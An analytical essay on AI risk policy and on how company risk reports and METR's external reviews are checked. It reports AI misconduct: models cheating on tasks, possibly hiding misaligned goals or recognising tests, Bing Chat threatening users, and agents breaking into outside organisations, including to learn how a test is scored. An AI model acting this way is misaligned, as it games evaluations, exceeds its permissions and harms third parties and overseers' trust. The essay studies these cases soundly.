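For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. They find little support for most of these links. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at preventing catastrophe.

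This shows that present harms still get attention, but critics argue that they would get more if people talked less about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so the two goals can compete for money. The paper does not come from neutral observers, since one co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

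### What the International AI Safety Report left out

A risk report's contents are better evidence than an opinion survey of whether future risks distract from present ones, because a report has limited space. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four from the 2026 edition when they narrowed its scope to emerging risks. This gives critics a very clear example of uncertain problems displacing documented ones.

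In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for narrowing the report, a change he says followed extensive consultation. He thinks careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier of AI because uncertainty is high there. A narrower report also complements other work, including that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

The 2026 edition still has sections on some present harms, including fraud, intimate images made without consent, and the labour market. The four missing subjects may get as much attention as before if the UN panel or someone else covers them equally well and the same officials read the result. A minister who reads only the *International AI Safety Report* will learn less about bias and privacy than she would have a year earlier. These omissions are stronger evidence for the distraction charge than the survey experiments are, but they concern one document and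 don't show whether budgets or laws were affected.

### Which side does the industry's interest favour?

Warnings could plausibly serve the industry, which is the second part of Lennard's charge. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* argued that doomsday stories fuel a race between countries to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. But a company that tells the public its product might kill everyone also invites strict regulation. Swoboda and colleagues point out that powerful industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down their dangers. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings.

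Others in the industry gain from reassurance. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said, according to Fortune (2024). He added that he should be one voice in the debate rather than drive it, but that he had been driving the debate over this bill.

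A company that already sells the most powerful models may benefit from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, while an investor in start-ups may lose from the same rules. The company therefore has a reason to overstate the danger, and the investor has a reason to understate it. Readers who know who profits from a claim have good reason to check it, but they cannot tell from that alone whether to raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

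### The demand for evidence before costly rules

SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models and companies that supply the computing power to train them to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee the models. One of the main disputes about the bill was whether lawmakers had enough evidence for such a law.

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argue that "highly committal policy" needs strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because a law based on a poor understanding of them may do more harm than good. They do not define "highly committal" or say how strong the evidence should be. The researchers expect much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and want a system for detecting early warnings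 "as soon as possible" rather than waiting for a disaster. They also propose a plan that sets out in advance how to respond to possible developments, so that people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do in each case.

The statement recommends that researchers study marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to the risk from existing tools such as search engines. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should keep to their existing rules for computer systems until they understand AI's marginal risks. He defines the term more narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If AI made telephone fraud ten times more common, the enormous added harm would count as marginal risk under the statement's definition but not under Casado's, because fraud is not a new class of risk.

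Casado supports his case with two warnings that he considers false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. People also expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 US presidential election, and he had not seen one meaningful example. His criticisms of these specific warnings are fair, but his evidence of safety dates from December 2024, and AI agents have since broken into several organisations' systems. Under a rule requiring proof of marginal risk, legislators could have passed new laws only after such attacks, and even the attacks might not have counted as proof.

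Newsom's position was more complicated than either side's quotations suggest. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he insisted that a state law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". His main complaint was that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computation needed to develop them. It would therefore have applied to harmless uses of large models. It would also have missed small, specialised models that he warned might prove just as dangerous, although that harm had not yet happened either.

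Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked a basis in evidence. In a press release from the California State Senate, he said that leading AI researchers had helped write it, and that the veto left powerful companies with only voluntary, unenforceable commitments.

### Why the existing evidence may be skewed

A high standard of evidence is harder to meet for dangers that are harder to study. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that dangers differ in this way, and that a government that acts only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some of them.

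Companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the incident.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a social group, and developers can train it not to. But the model may still associate the group with less flattering words and ideas, which is harder to detect.

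Finally, a record without accidents can reassure people too much. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, and the engineers had much better evidence in the warnings. Even a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would complete nine flights about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

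Problems with disclosure and measurement affect the evidence for present harms as much as for future ones. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who dismissed rules against AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because he had not seen massive evidence of such discrimination. People worried about bias often compete for attention with people worried about extinction, but demands for more evidence can prevent action on either concern.

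Casper and colleagues also doubt that AI researchers will correct the imbalance on their own. Most computer science professors have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. In a sample of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, values related to performance were far more common than ethical principles or user rights. These findings suggest that researchers are likely to study AI's benefits more thoroughly than its harms, though they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

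### Tobacco, fossil fuels and delay

Companies have used demands for evidence to delay regulation before. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They compare these with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047 because of its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks", and invite readers to guess which quotation is about AI. They also cite S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped with his company's campaign of denial and later regretted it. He called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

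The comparison shows that people can abuse the argument, but the similar wording proves little. In 1965 the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence, since the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who opposed warning labels on saccharin in 1977 could have used the doctor's words and been right about the danger, as the review of false alarms found. Asking people what evidence would satisfy them, and whether they support measures that would produce it, helps distinguish an honest request for evidence from a delaying tactic.

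Casper and colleagues apply that test to the proposals of Bommasani and colleagues and find them well-meaning but too vague. For instance, one of the proposed goals is a classification of AI risks, although researchers had already published a detailed one. Unless the goals are made clearer, an opponent of regulation could always claim that nobody had met them.

Casper and colleagues also say that five of the 17 researchers had commercial positions that the statement left out, since it listed only universities and research institutes. The five included the vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. AI regulation might affect all four companies. In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several of them had other affiliations and were expressing personal views, but it did not name the companies.

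All 17 gave a fuller answer in July 2025, when they and three other researchers published a longer proposal. This time they listed outside interests, including those of three of the five people Casper and colleagues had named. The positions of the other two may have changed by then. The list also showed that another member of the original group worked part-time for Meta.

The charge was fair, because readers of a political statement should know who might gain from it. But it does not refute the argument that costly laws need strong evidence. Casado, who admits his interest, demands more proof than the 17 researchers did, so hidden ties cannot be the only reason for such a view.

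### Where the two camps agree

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they work and what they must document. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it strengthens the case for documentation rules, because those rules produce the evidence lawmakers lack.

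Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. Governments could require developers to register their most powerful models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, report serious incidents and describe how they would shut a system down. Governments could also give whistleblowers legal protection. By the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures by February 2025, and the United States one.

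Legal risk is a strong reason not to let companies decide for themselves whether to record the dangers they find. Lawyers often advise businesses not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. A company that investigates its own products honestly may therefore end up worse off than one that avoids finding out. Requiring every developer to keep the same records removes that disadvantage.

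The researchers who had asked for strong evidence likewise recommended, in a 2025 proposal, that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, protect independent researchers from legal action, and require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation.

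California followed a similar path. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to help design new safeguards. Li was hardly neutral, since she had opposed the bill and her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group published in June 2025, emphasises transparency, outside audits and the reporting of harmful events, and cites tobacco and climate change as historical lessons, according to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. It also warns of potentially irreversible harm, but acknowledges that "experts disagree on the probability of these risks" (quoted in Government Technology).

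Newsom objected to choosing models by the amount of computation, and the 2025 proposal warns against relying on that measure alone. Casper and colleagues defend it for process rules, arguing that a badly chosen limit would at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call "practically negligible". That probably understates the burden on small developers, and a limit that is too high would miss the small, dangerous models that worried Newsom. But they are right that a badly chosen limit does far less damage in a reporting rule than in a ban.

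### How probable does a danger have to be?

A calculation with invented figures shows why reporting, monitoring and restriction need different amounts of evidence. Suppose a possible disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a measure would halve it. If the disaster has probability *p*, the measure prevents 500 × *p* units of harm on average, so it is worth adopting when *p* is greater than its cost, in the same units, divided by 500.

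| Measure | Cost in units | Worth adopting if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1 | 0.2% |
| Monitoring | 10 | 2% |
| Restriction | 100 | 20% |

The 20% limit comes from comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. A government that restricts AI when there is no danger loses 100 units. If it fails to restrict AI when the danger is real, it loses 400, which is the 500 units of harm it could have prevented minus the 100 it would have lost by restricting AI. The second loss is four times the first, so the government should restrict AI once there is at least a 20% chance that the danger is real.

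People can therefore disagree widely about a probability and still agree about most measures. With these invented costs, the 2022 tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI specialists (3%) would both favour the measure that costs 1 unit and reject the one that costs 100, and would disagree only about the one that costs 10.

The table assumes that every measure halves the harm, which favors reporting, because a report does not itself stop an attack. If reporting reduced the harm by only 1%, it would save 10 × *p* units, which is more than 1 unit only if the probability of disaster is above 10%. The table also assumes that restriction works, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to backfire. Suppose a restriction has a 60% chance of halving the harm and a 40% chance of increasing it by half. On average, it would reduce the harm by only 10%. Even if the disaster were certain, it would save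 at most 100 units, so it would never save more than it cost.

Reporting and monitoring are valuable mostly because they improve later decisions. Suppose the probability that the danger is real is 10%, too low to justify the restriction. A perfect monitoring system would let the government restrict AI only if the danger was real, and the government would then gain 400 units. Monitoring would therefore be worth up to 40 units on average (10% of 400), even though it prevents nothing by itself.

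Real monitoring makes both kinds of mistake. If it detects only half of the real dangers and also raises an alarm in 10% of the safe cases, its value falls to 11 units, which is 20 from the dangers it catches minus 9 from needless restrictions. If it raises an alarm in 25% of the safe cases, it is worth nothing, because the probability of real danger after an alarm would be only about 18%. That is below the 20% limit, so the government would be right to ignore the alarm. Too many false alarms can therefore make a warning system useless, even if it detects as many real dangers as before.

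When to act also depends on whether monitoring would reveal the danger in time. Bommasani and colleagues' approach of watching closely and preparing responses in advance works well for a danger that grows visibly, such as AI's ability to help hackers. It works badly for a system that hides its goals until people can no longer stop it, because monitoring might detect nothing before then. People who think that scenario is likely have a reason to accept burdensome measures earlier, while those who find it fanciful can wait for better evidence, though they would be unprepared if they were wrong.

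### When the stakes are enormous

If the harm is large enough, almost any probability seems to justify almost any measure. Suppose human extinction counts as a billion units of harm. A restriction that does 100 units of harm and halves the probability of extinction would then be worthwhile if that probability were above 1 in 5 million. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, because it would prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later, any probability above zero is enough to justify the restriction, as in Pascal's wager. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such reasoning would make extinction everybody's top priority all the time.

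They do not think removing infinity from the calculation solves the problem. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.

Bengio's reply that the probability is not tiny would hold even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, which amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. People buy insurance against much less likely events, and this is not usually called Pascal's wager. The argument will not persuade readers who distrust the figure itself.

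A second reply accepts that the probability may be tiny, but points out that the stakes can be enormous on both sides. Suppose a restriction would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million because it would slow down a dangerous project, but raise it by the same amount because a more careless country would take the lead. The effects cancel out, however bad extinction is. Supporters of the restriction therefore need evidence that it is more likely to help than to harm, and opponents who predict that it would backfire need evidence too.

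The principle that greater harms deserve attention at lower probabilities is easier to defend if "attention" means investigation rather than restriction. A danger can be likely enough to discuss without being likely enough to justify banning a technology. *Big bang, low bar*, whose title expresses the principle, discusses the *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

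Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities and do some good even if the danger is negligible. One reader agreed but asked whether such policies should also do good if the danger is high. Repairing software flaws meets both conditions, because ordinary criminals exploit the same flaws that an AI agent would. Incident reporting probably does too, because the records would also reveal fraud and privacy violations. A ban on releasing downloadable models is harder to defend this way, because researchers and small companies would lose useful tools for little benefit if the danger is negligible.

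## How risk reports are checked and judged

A reporting rule is worthwhile only if the reports are reliable. Readers cannot compare a forecast of catastrophe with the outcome in time to act on it, but they can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, who examined the report before publication, and what result its authors would accept as proof that they were wrong. After some months, readers can also compare the report's more immediate claims with events.

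### Sceptics among the authors

Bengio and colleagues put the *International AI Safety Report* through two rounds of review. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on a combined draft. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer could force a change. Bengio, as chair, was ultimately responsible for the text.

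Some of the participants disagree in public about how dangerous AI is. Sayash Kapoor was a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with him, was a senior adviser. Geoffrey Hinton, who thought a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable", was also a senior adviser. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who have disagreed about how much evidence a law needs, were both in the writing group.

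Well-informed sceptics among the contributors had a chance to object to a misread study or an exaggerated claim before publication. Their participation is not an endorsement, and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even of the chair. However, such a mixed group may settle on wording that everyone can accept. A sentence such as "Some experts think this implausible, while others think it plausible" is accurate, but it gives a minister little help in deciding which experts have the better arguments.

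Some reviewers also had a commercial interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the report, which assesses their products. Civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed it too.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected and why. A similar record for the AI report would show what Narayanan and Hinton each wanted to change. The IPCC also asks governments to approve its summary line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later but lets them soften the wording. Governments have no such power over the AI report, because their nominees give only technical feedback.

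### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The IPCC's guidance of 2010 gives authors a fixed vocabulary for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree. These levels no longer correspond to percentages, as they did in the earlier version that Hansen and Tickner used.

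Authors can use separate scales for confidence and likelihood to describe an extreme outcome without claiming to know its probability. In 2021 the IPCC warned that very high emissions could raise sea levels by nearly two metres by 2100, well above its "likely" range. It had low confidence in this figure because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets collapse, and it gave no likelihood. It still told governments that they could not rule out this outcome. A risk report could describe loss of control of AI in the same way.

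The IPCC's likelihood terms would need finer steps at the bottom to be useful for AI. The tournament's AI specialists put extinction by 2100 at 3%, which is "very unlikely" on this scale. The superforecasters put it at 0.38%, which is "exceptionally unlikely". A probability of one in a million would get the same label as 0.38%, though a government might respond very differently to the two.

Anthropic's risk ratings are harder to interpret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which makes the final rating "kind of vibey". One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

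Anthropic puts a number on part of its sabotage assessment by concentrating on sabotage that could increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. An increase from 2% to 3% would qualify, for example. But Anthropic describes the likelihood of those catastrophes in words rather than numbers, so readers can't work out the absolute increase.

### What METR could see

The most detailed outside checks of a company's risk reports come from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's claims in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. For each major claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and completely ("adequacy of information") and whether the reasoning supported the claim ("analytical rigor"). It then said whether it agreed with the claim, and could also use evidence from elsewhere to decide. It graded its objections by whether they threatened the main conclusion,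 and recommended further tests and safeguards.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the full text of the risk report, including the passages Anthropic later removed from the public version, as well as a draft of the company's internal review and samples of its test data. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that the company knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would mislead a reader.

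Anthropic first said that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and investigators would then see nothing wrong. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found on review that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report.

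METR interviewed only one employee to check the accuracy of Anthropic's answers, and it could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into training the newer model. A company that wanted to mislead METR could probably have done so, at least for a while.

METR also reviewed the redactions in Anthropic (2025) and found them reasonable. The company had removed text that might help someone misuse AI or that would reveal commercial secrets. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR examined five more redactions and thought that only one passage contained information the company could have released with little downside. Anthropic promised some external reviewers similar access for its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. Readers cannot see the missing text, so it helps when someone outside the company confirms that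 it does not change the conclusion.

The reviews led to changes. An earlier version of the October review listed six significant and 17 minor objections. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, a few of them new. In March, Anthropic's revisions removed another two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both the original and the revised text that month. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original, which shows how good Anthropic's report was before METR commented on it.

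### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all three times, but for different reasons.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | The models might pursue bad goals without revealing them in their written reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | The model might recognise tests, and little evidence limits what it can do |
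| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe through automated research is very low | The evidence came mainly from a small survey, and the argument missed a route to danger |

In March, METR was unsure about one of Anthropic's four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers. METR knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although the two sets of runs were not strictly comparable. METR suspected that other problems remained undetected.

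It accepted the overall conclusion partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is reasonable but weaker if companies discover incidents slowly. If every incident took three months to come to light, a month without reports would give no information about whether any had occurred.

In May, METR (2026) raised a stronger objection, that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, in which AI systems do the work of scientists and engineers. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because nobody had credibly reported, in months of public use, that the model had automated any important scientific field.

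Anthropic's main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 30% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was one in a million. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

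The answers also changed after the survey. At first, three of the 16 thought the model was likely to reach this level within three months, and two thought it already had. Anthropic contacted those five people and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, but noted that an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a direct conversation than on a form.

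METR's March review had repeated the claim in Anthropic's report that all five changed their answers to negative ones. By May, Anthropic had told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In a second review of the same evidence, METR listed the claim as a significant error in Anthropic's report and expected the company to correct it.

METR also identified a gap in Anthropic's argument that the danger was very low if AI could not fully automate AI research. AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. Suppose, for illustration, that a team spends 90% of its time writing software, running experiments and analysing results, and 10% deciding what to do next. If AI made the 90% almost instantaneous, the team would progress about ten times as fast, even though its research was not fully automated.

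Anthropic paid more attention to this possibility in its August edition. According to thezvi, it treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by automation as a possible early warning. It also reported results on CoBench, which tests whether models can find the causes of real technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company's strongest internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. Critics can dispute the 85%, but Anthropic has at least named a result that would change its assessment, which a survey whose lowest option was "below 50%" could not provide.

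### Reviewing an argument and building one

A reviewer who checks a company's argument starts with the dangers the company chose to examine and relies mostly on evidence the company supplies. She can find a weak inference or a miscounted answer, but she is less likely to discover a danger the company never considered or a fact it didn't know about itself.

An independent assessment starts with a question the assessor has chosen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was closer to this, because METR chose to ask whether AI agents inside four leading companies could start a rogue deployment. METR examined each company as a whole, rather than one product, over a fixed period from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

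METR grouped six main facts under three headings: means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It drew on its own tests of public and internal models, information from the companies, and published research. METR could also read the internal models' full written reasoning, which companies often show to outsiders only as a summary.

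An assessor can use these headings to reach a moderate conclusion. For example, an agent with a strong motive but no means is not dangerous yet, and a capable agent with no motive may become dangerous if a person misuses it. Critics can also use them to say exactly which judgement they dispute.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of March and May. But METR is candid about how much the project still depended on their goodwill:

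- A company could leave without anyone announcing it, until it approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned this in the report only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR needs good relations with the companies, and this affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

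If companies can leave a risk assessment without public notice, the published assessments could mislead readers even if every sentence in them were true. Suppose ten companies join such assessments over several years, and the three with the most alarming results leave. Readers would see seven fairly reassuring assessments and have no way of knowing about the other three. Requiring assessors to name every company that starts an assessment would solve this problem without revealing any secrets.

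A commenter on METR's post wrote that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation. That is true while participation is voluntary. A law requiring outside evaluations would reverse this, because a company would then need an evaluator to operate.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A second round would be most informative if METR kept the same questions and definitions, so that readers could see whether agents had become harder to remove.

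### What the reports got right before July

The incidents that companies have disclosed since July 2026 are a first, rough check on these reports. The dates matter because a report can be judged only on the period and systems it covered.

| Report | Evidence up to | Relevant judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | February 2026 | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible |
| METR, May 2026 | 16 March 2026 | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones |
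| Anthropic, August 2026 | 15 July 2026 | Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low |

Later events seem to support METR's warning. By the end of September, all four companies in its study had disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations. The attack on Hugging Face also involved agents cooperating with each other, which OpenAI had not planned.

METR's judgement is harder to confirm. A rogue deployment runs without human knowledge or permission. OpenAI's staff had started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the agents had permission to run but not to do what they did. This was not a rogue deployment under a strict reading of the definition, though it was a small one under a looser reading. Nobody knows how robust it was, because nobody tried to remove the agents during the attack.

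METR had also used the word "plausibly", so its claim could have been correct even if no incident had occurred all year. Its forecast that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust "in the coming months" is also difficult to grade, because METR gave neither a date nor a measure of robustness. The report was a useful warning, but almost no outcome could have proved it wrong.

METR's evidence window also ended 114 days before the Hugging Face attack began. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would have grown by about three quarters during the gap, fast enough that a report on AI agents could go out of date while it was still being edited.

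Anthropic's February rating is even harder to test. It concerned the risk that a model would tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) do not contradict the rating, because they affected other organisations and caused no catastrophe, and at least one involved Mythos 5, a later model than the one at the centre of the February report.

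In a later assessment, Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given. It also found that Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real. Someone could read the first finding as support for the February rating and the second as a reason to doubt it.

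METR had foreseen this difficulty in March, when it complained that Anthropic had not said how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would contradict its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. METR had already asked for more predictions in October. If Anthropic had set such a limit, people could have checked in July whether its models had crossed it. Instead, the company had to decide afterwards how much the incidents mattered.

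The incidents also show that a few weeks without reported incidents prove little. The earliest of Anthropic's three took place in April, but the company began looking for such cases only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own, according to Rep. Casar's office. The office saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's systems would otherwise have caught them. METR's March review came before all three, so it could not have found them.

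In August, Anthropic revised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. METR had not reviewed the sections on these weapons. It might have missed the lapse even if it had, because a reviewer who relies on a company's account of its safeguards will usually repeat the company's mistakes.

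### How Anthropic reached "low" in August

Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, a month after the end of the period it formally covered. The report cites recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for raising its misalignment rating, although the company began searching for incidents after that period. Including them was sensible, because a rating that ignored known incidents would have misled readers, but it makes the stated coverage date a poor guide to what Anthropic knew.

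The argument starts from eight routes by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as corrupting the training data of future models or undermining decisions within a major government. For misalignment that has not yet come to light, Anthropic distinguishes between the pervasive kind, which would appear across many situations, and the kind that appears only in particular contexts. It breaks down the expected harm as follows:

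expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

thezvi accepts the equation but doubts some of the values. Anthropic thinks that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. He replies that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would have failed to detect it, and would therefore be unlikely to have prevented its effects.

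An example with invented numbers shows why this objection matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance of hidden, pervasive misalignment. If safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm, the expected loss is 0.4% of the full harm. If they would prevent only 10%, it is 0.9%, more than twice as much. Both figures are small because the assumed chance of misalignment is small, so the rating depends mainly on how sure Anthropic can be that it would have noticed pervasive misalignment.

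thezvi also objects to the list of eight routes. Anthropic included the dangers it had thought about, and it had naturally thought about how to prevent them. Showing that each is unlikely says less about dangers that did not occur to anybody. The events at OpenAI are his example, since most of the damage there was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, including disruption to OpenAI's own training process. METR had taken a more favourable view of this method in March, when it accepted that low risk on eight similar routes indicated low sabotage risk overall. The July attack gives thezvi's objection more force, because agents that break into another company to find out how a test is scored do not fit neatly into any of the eight.

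He found the report more open than he had expected and praised Anthropic for disclosing mistakes that it could have hidden. But he assumed that the report contained the company's best arguments. These were weaker than he had expected, so reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk was low. He would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

### Six tests for a risk report

These cases suggest six questions that a reader without technical training can ask about any claim in a risk report. The table applies them to Anthropic's August rating of "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings.

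| Question | Why it matters | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Can readers trace the sources? | Others can then find mistakes | In part: outsiders cannot evaluate some of the internal evidence |
| Do the authors explain how the harm would happen? | Critics can dispute a particular step | Yes, by eight routes, though the list may be too narrow |
| Do they separate probability from confidence? | A well-supported estimate is less likely to change | No |
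| Do they make dated predictions? | Events can prove them wrong | No: the rating covers only existing models |
| Did someone independent review the claim? | Authors overlook their own mistakes and may have an interest in the answer | In part |
| Do they correct errors openly? | Readers learn how far to trust the next report | Yes: Anthropic revised a rating from February |

On the third question, Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios and others reported the change as an increase in the estimated risk, though part of it was a loss of confidence in the estimate. If Anthropic had rated risk and confidence on separate scales, it could have kept the risk at "very low" and lowered its confidence from, say, high to medium. Readers would then have known that the company had found reasons to doubt its methods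 rather than clear evidence of greater danger.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, according to thezvi. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes did review a section on this threat, subject to Anthropic's veto. The report also contains a review by Claude, which raised one of the same concerns as thezvi. A model can be good at finding gaps in an argument, but nobody should count it as an independent judge of whether models like itself are trustworthy.

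A claim can fail several of these tests and still be true. Anthropic's misalignment risk may well be low. The tests indicate how much a reader who cannot examine the evidence should rely on the company's word, and which changes would make the next report more useful.

Anthropic could improve its answers to the third and fourth questions without revealing any secrets. For example, it might write (the figures here are invented): "We estimate a 0.5% chance that one of our models will cause more than $1 billion in damage through misaligned actions by 15 January 2027. Our confidence is medium, because we recently failed to notice three intrusions for months." As with Hubinger's estimate, a period without such damage would hardly test this figure. The company could therefore add a prediction about something more common, which anyone could check in January. It might give a 70% chance that it will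 find no further intrusions into outside organisations by then, provided that it also commits to searching for them.
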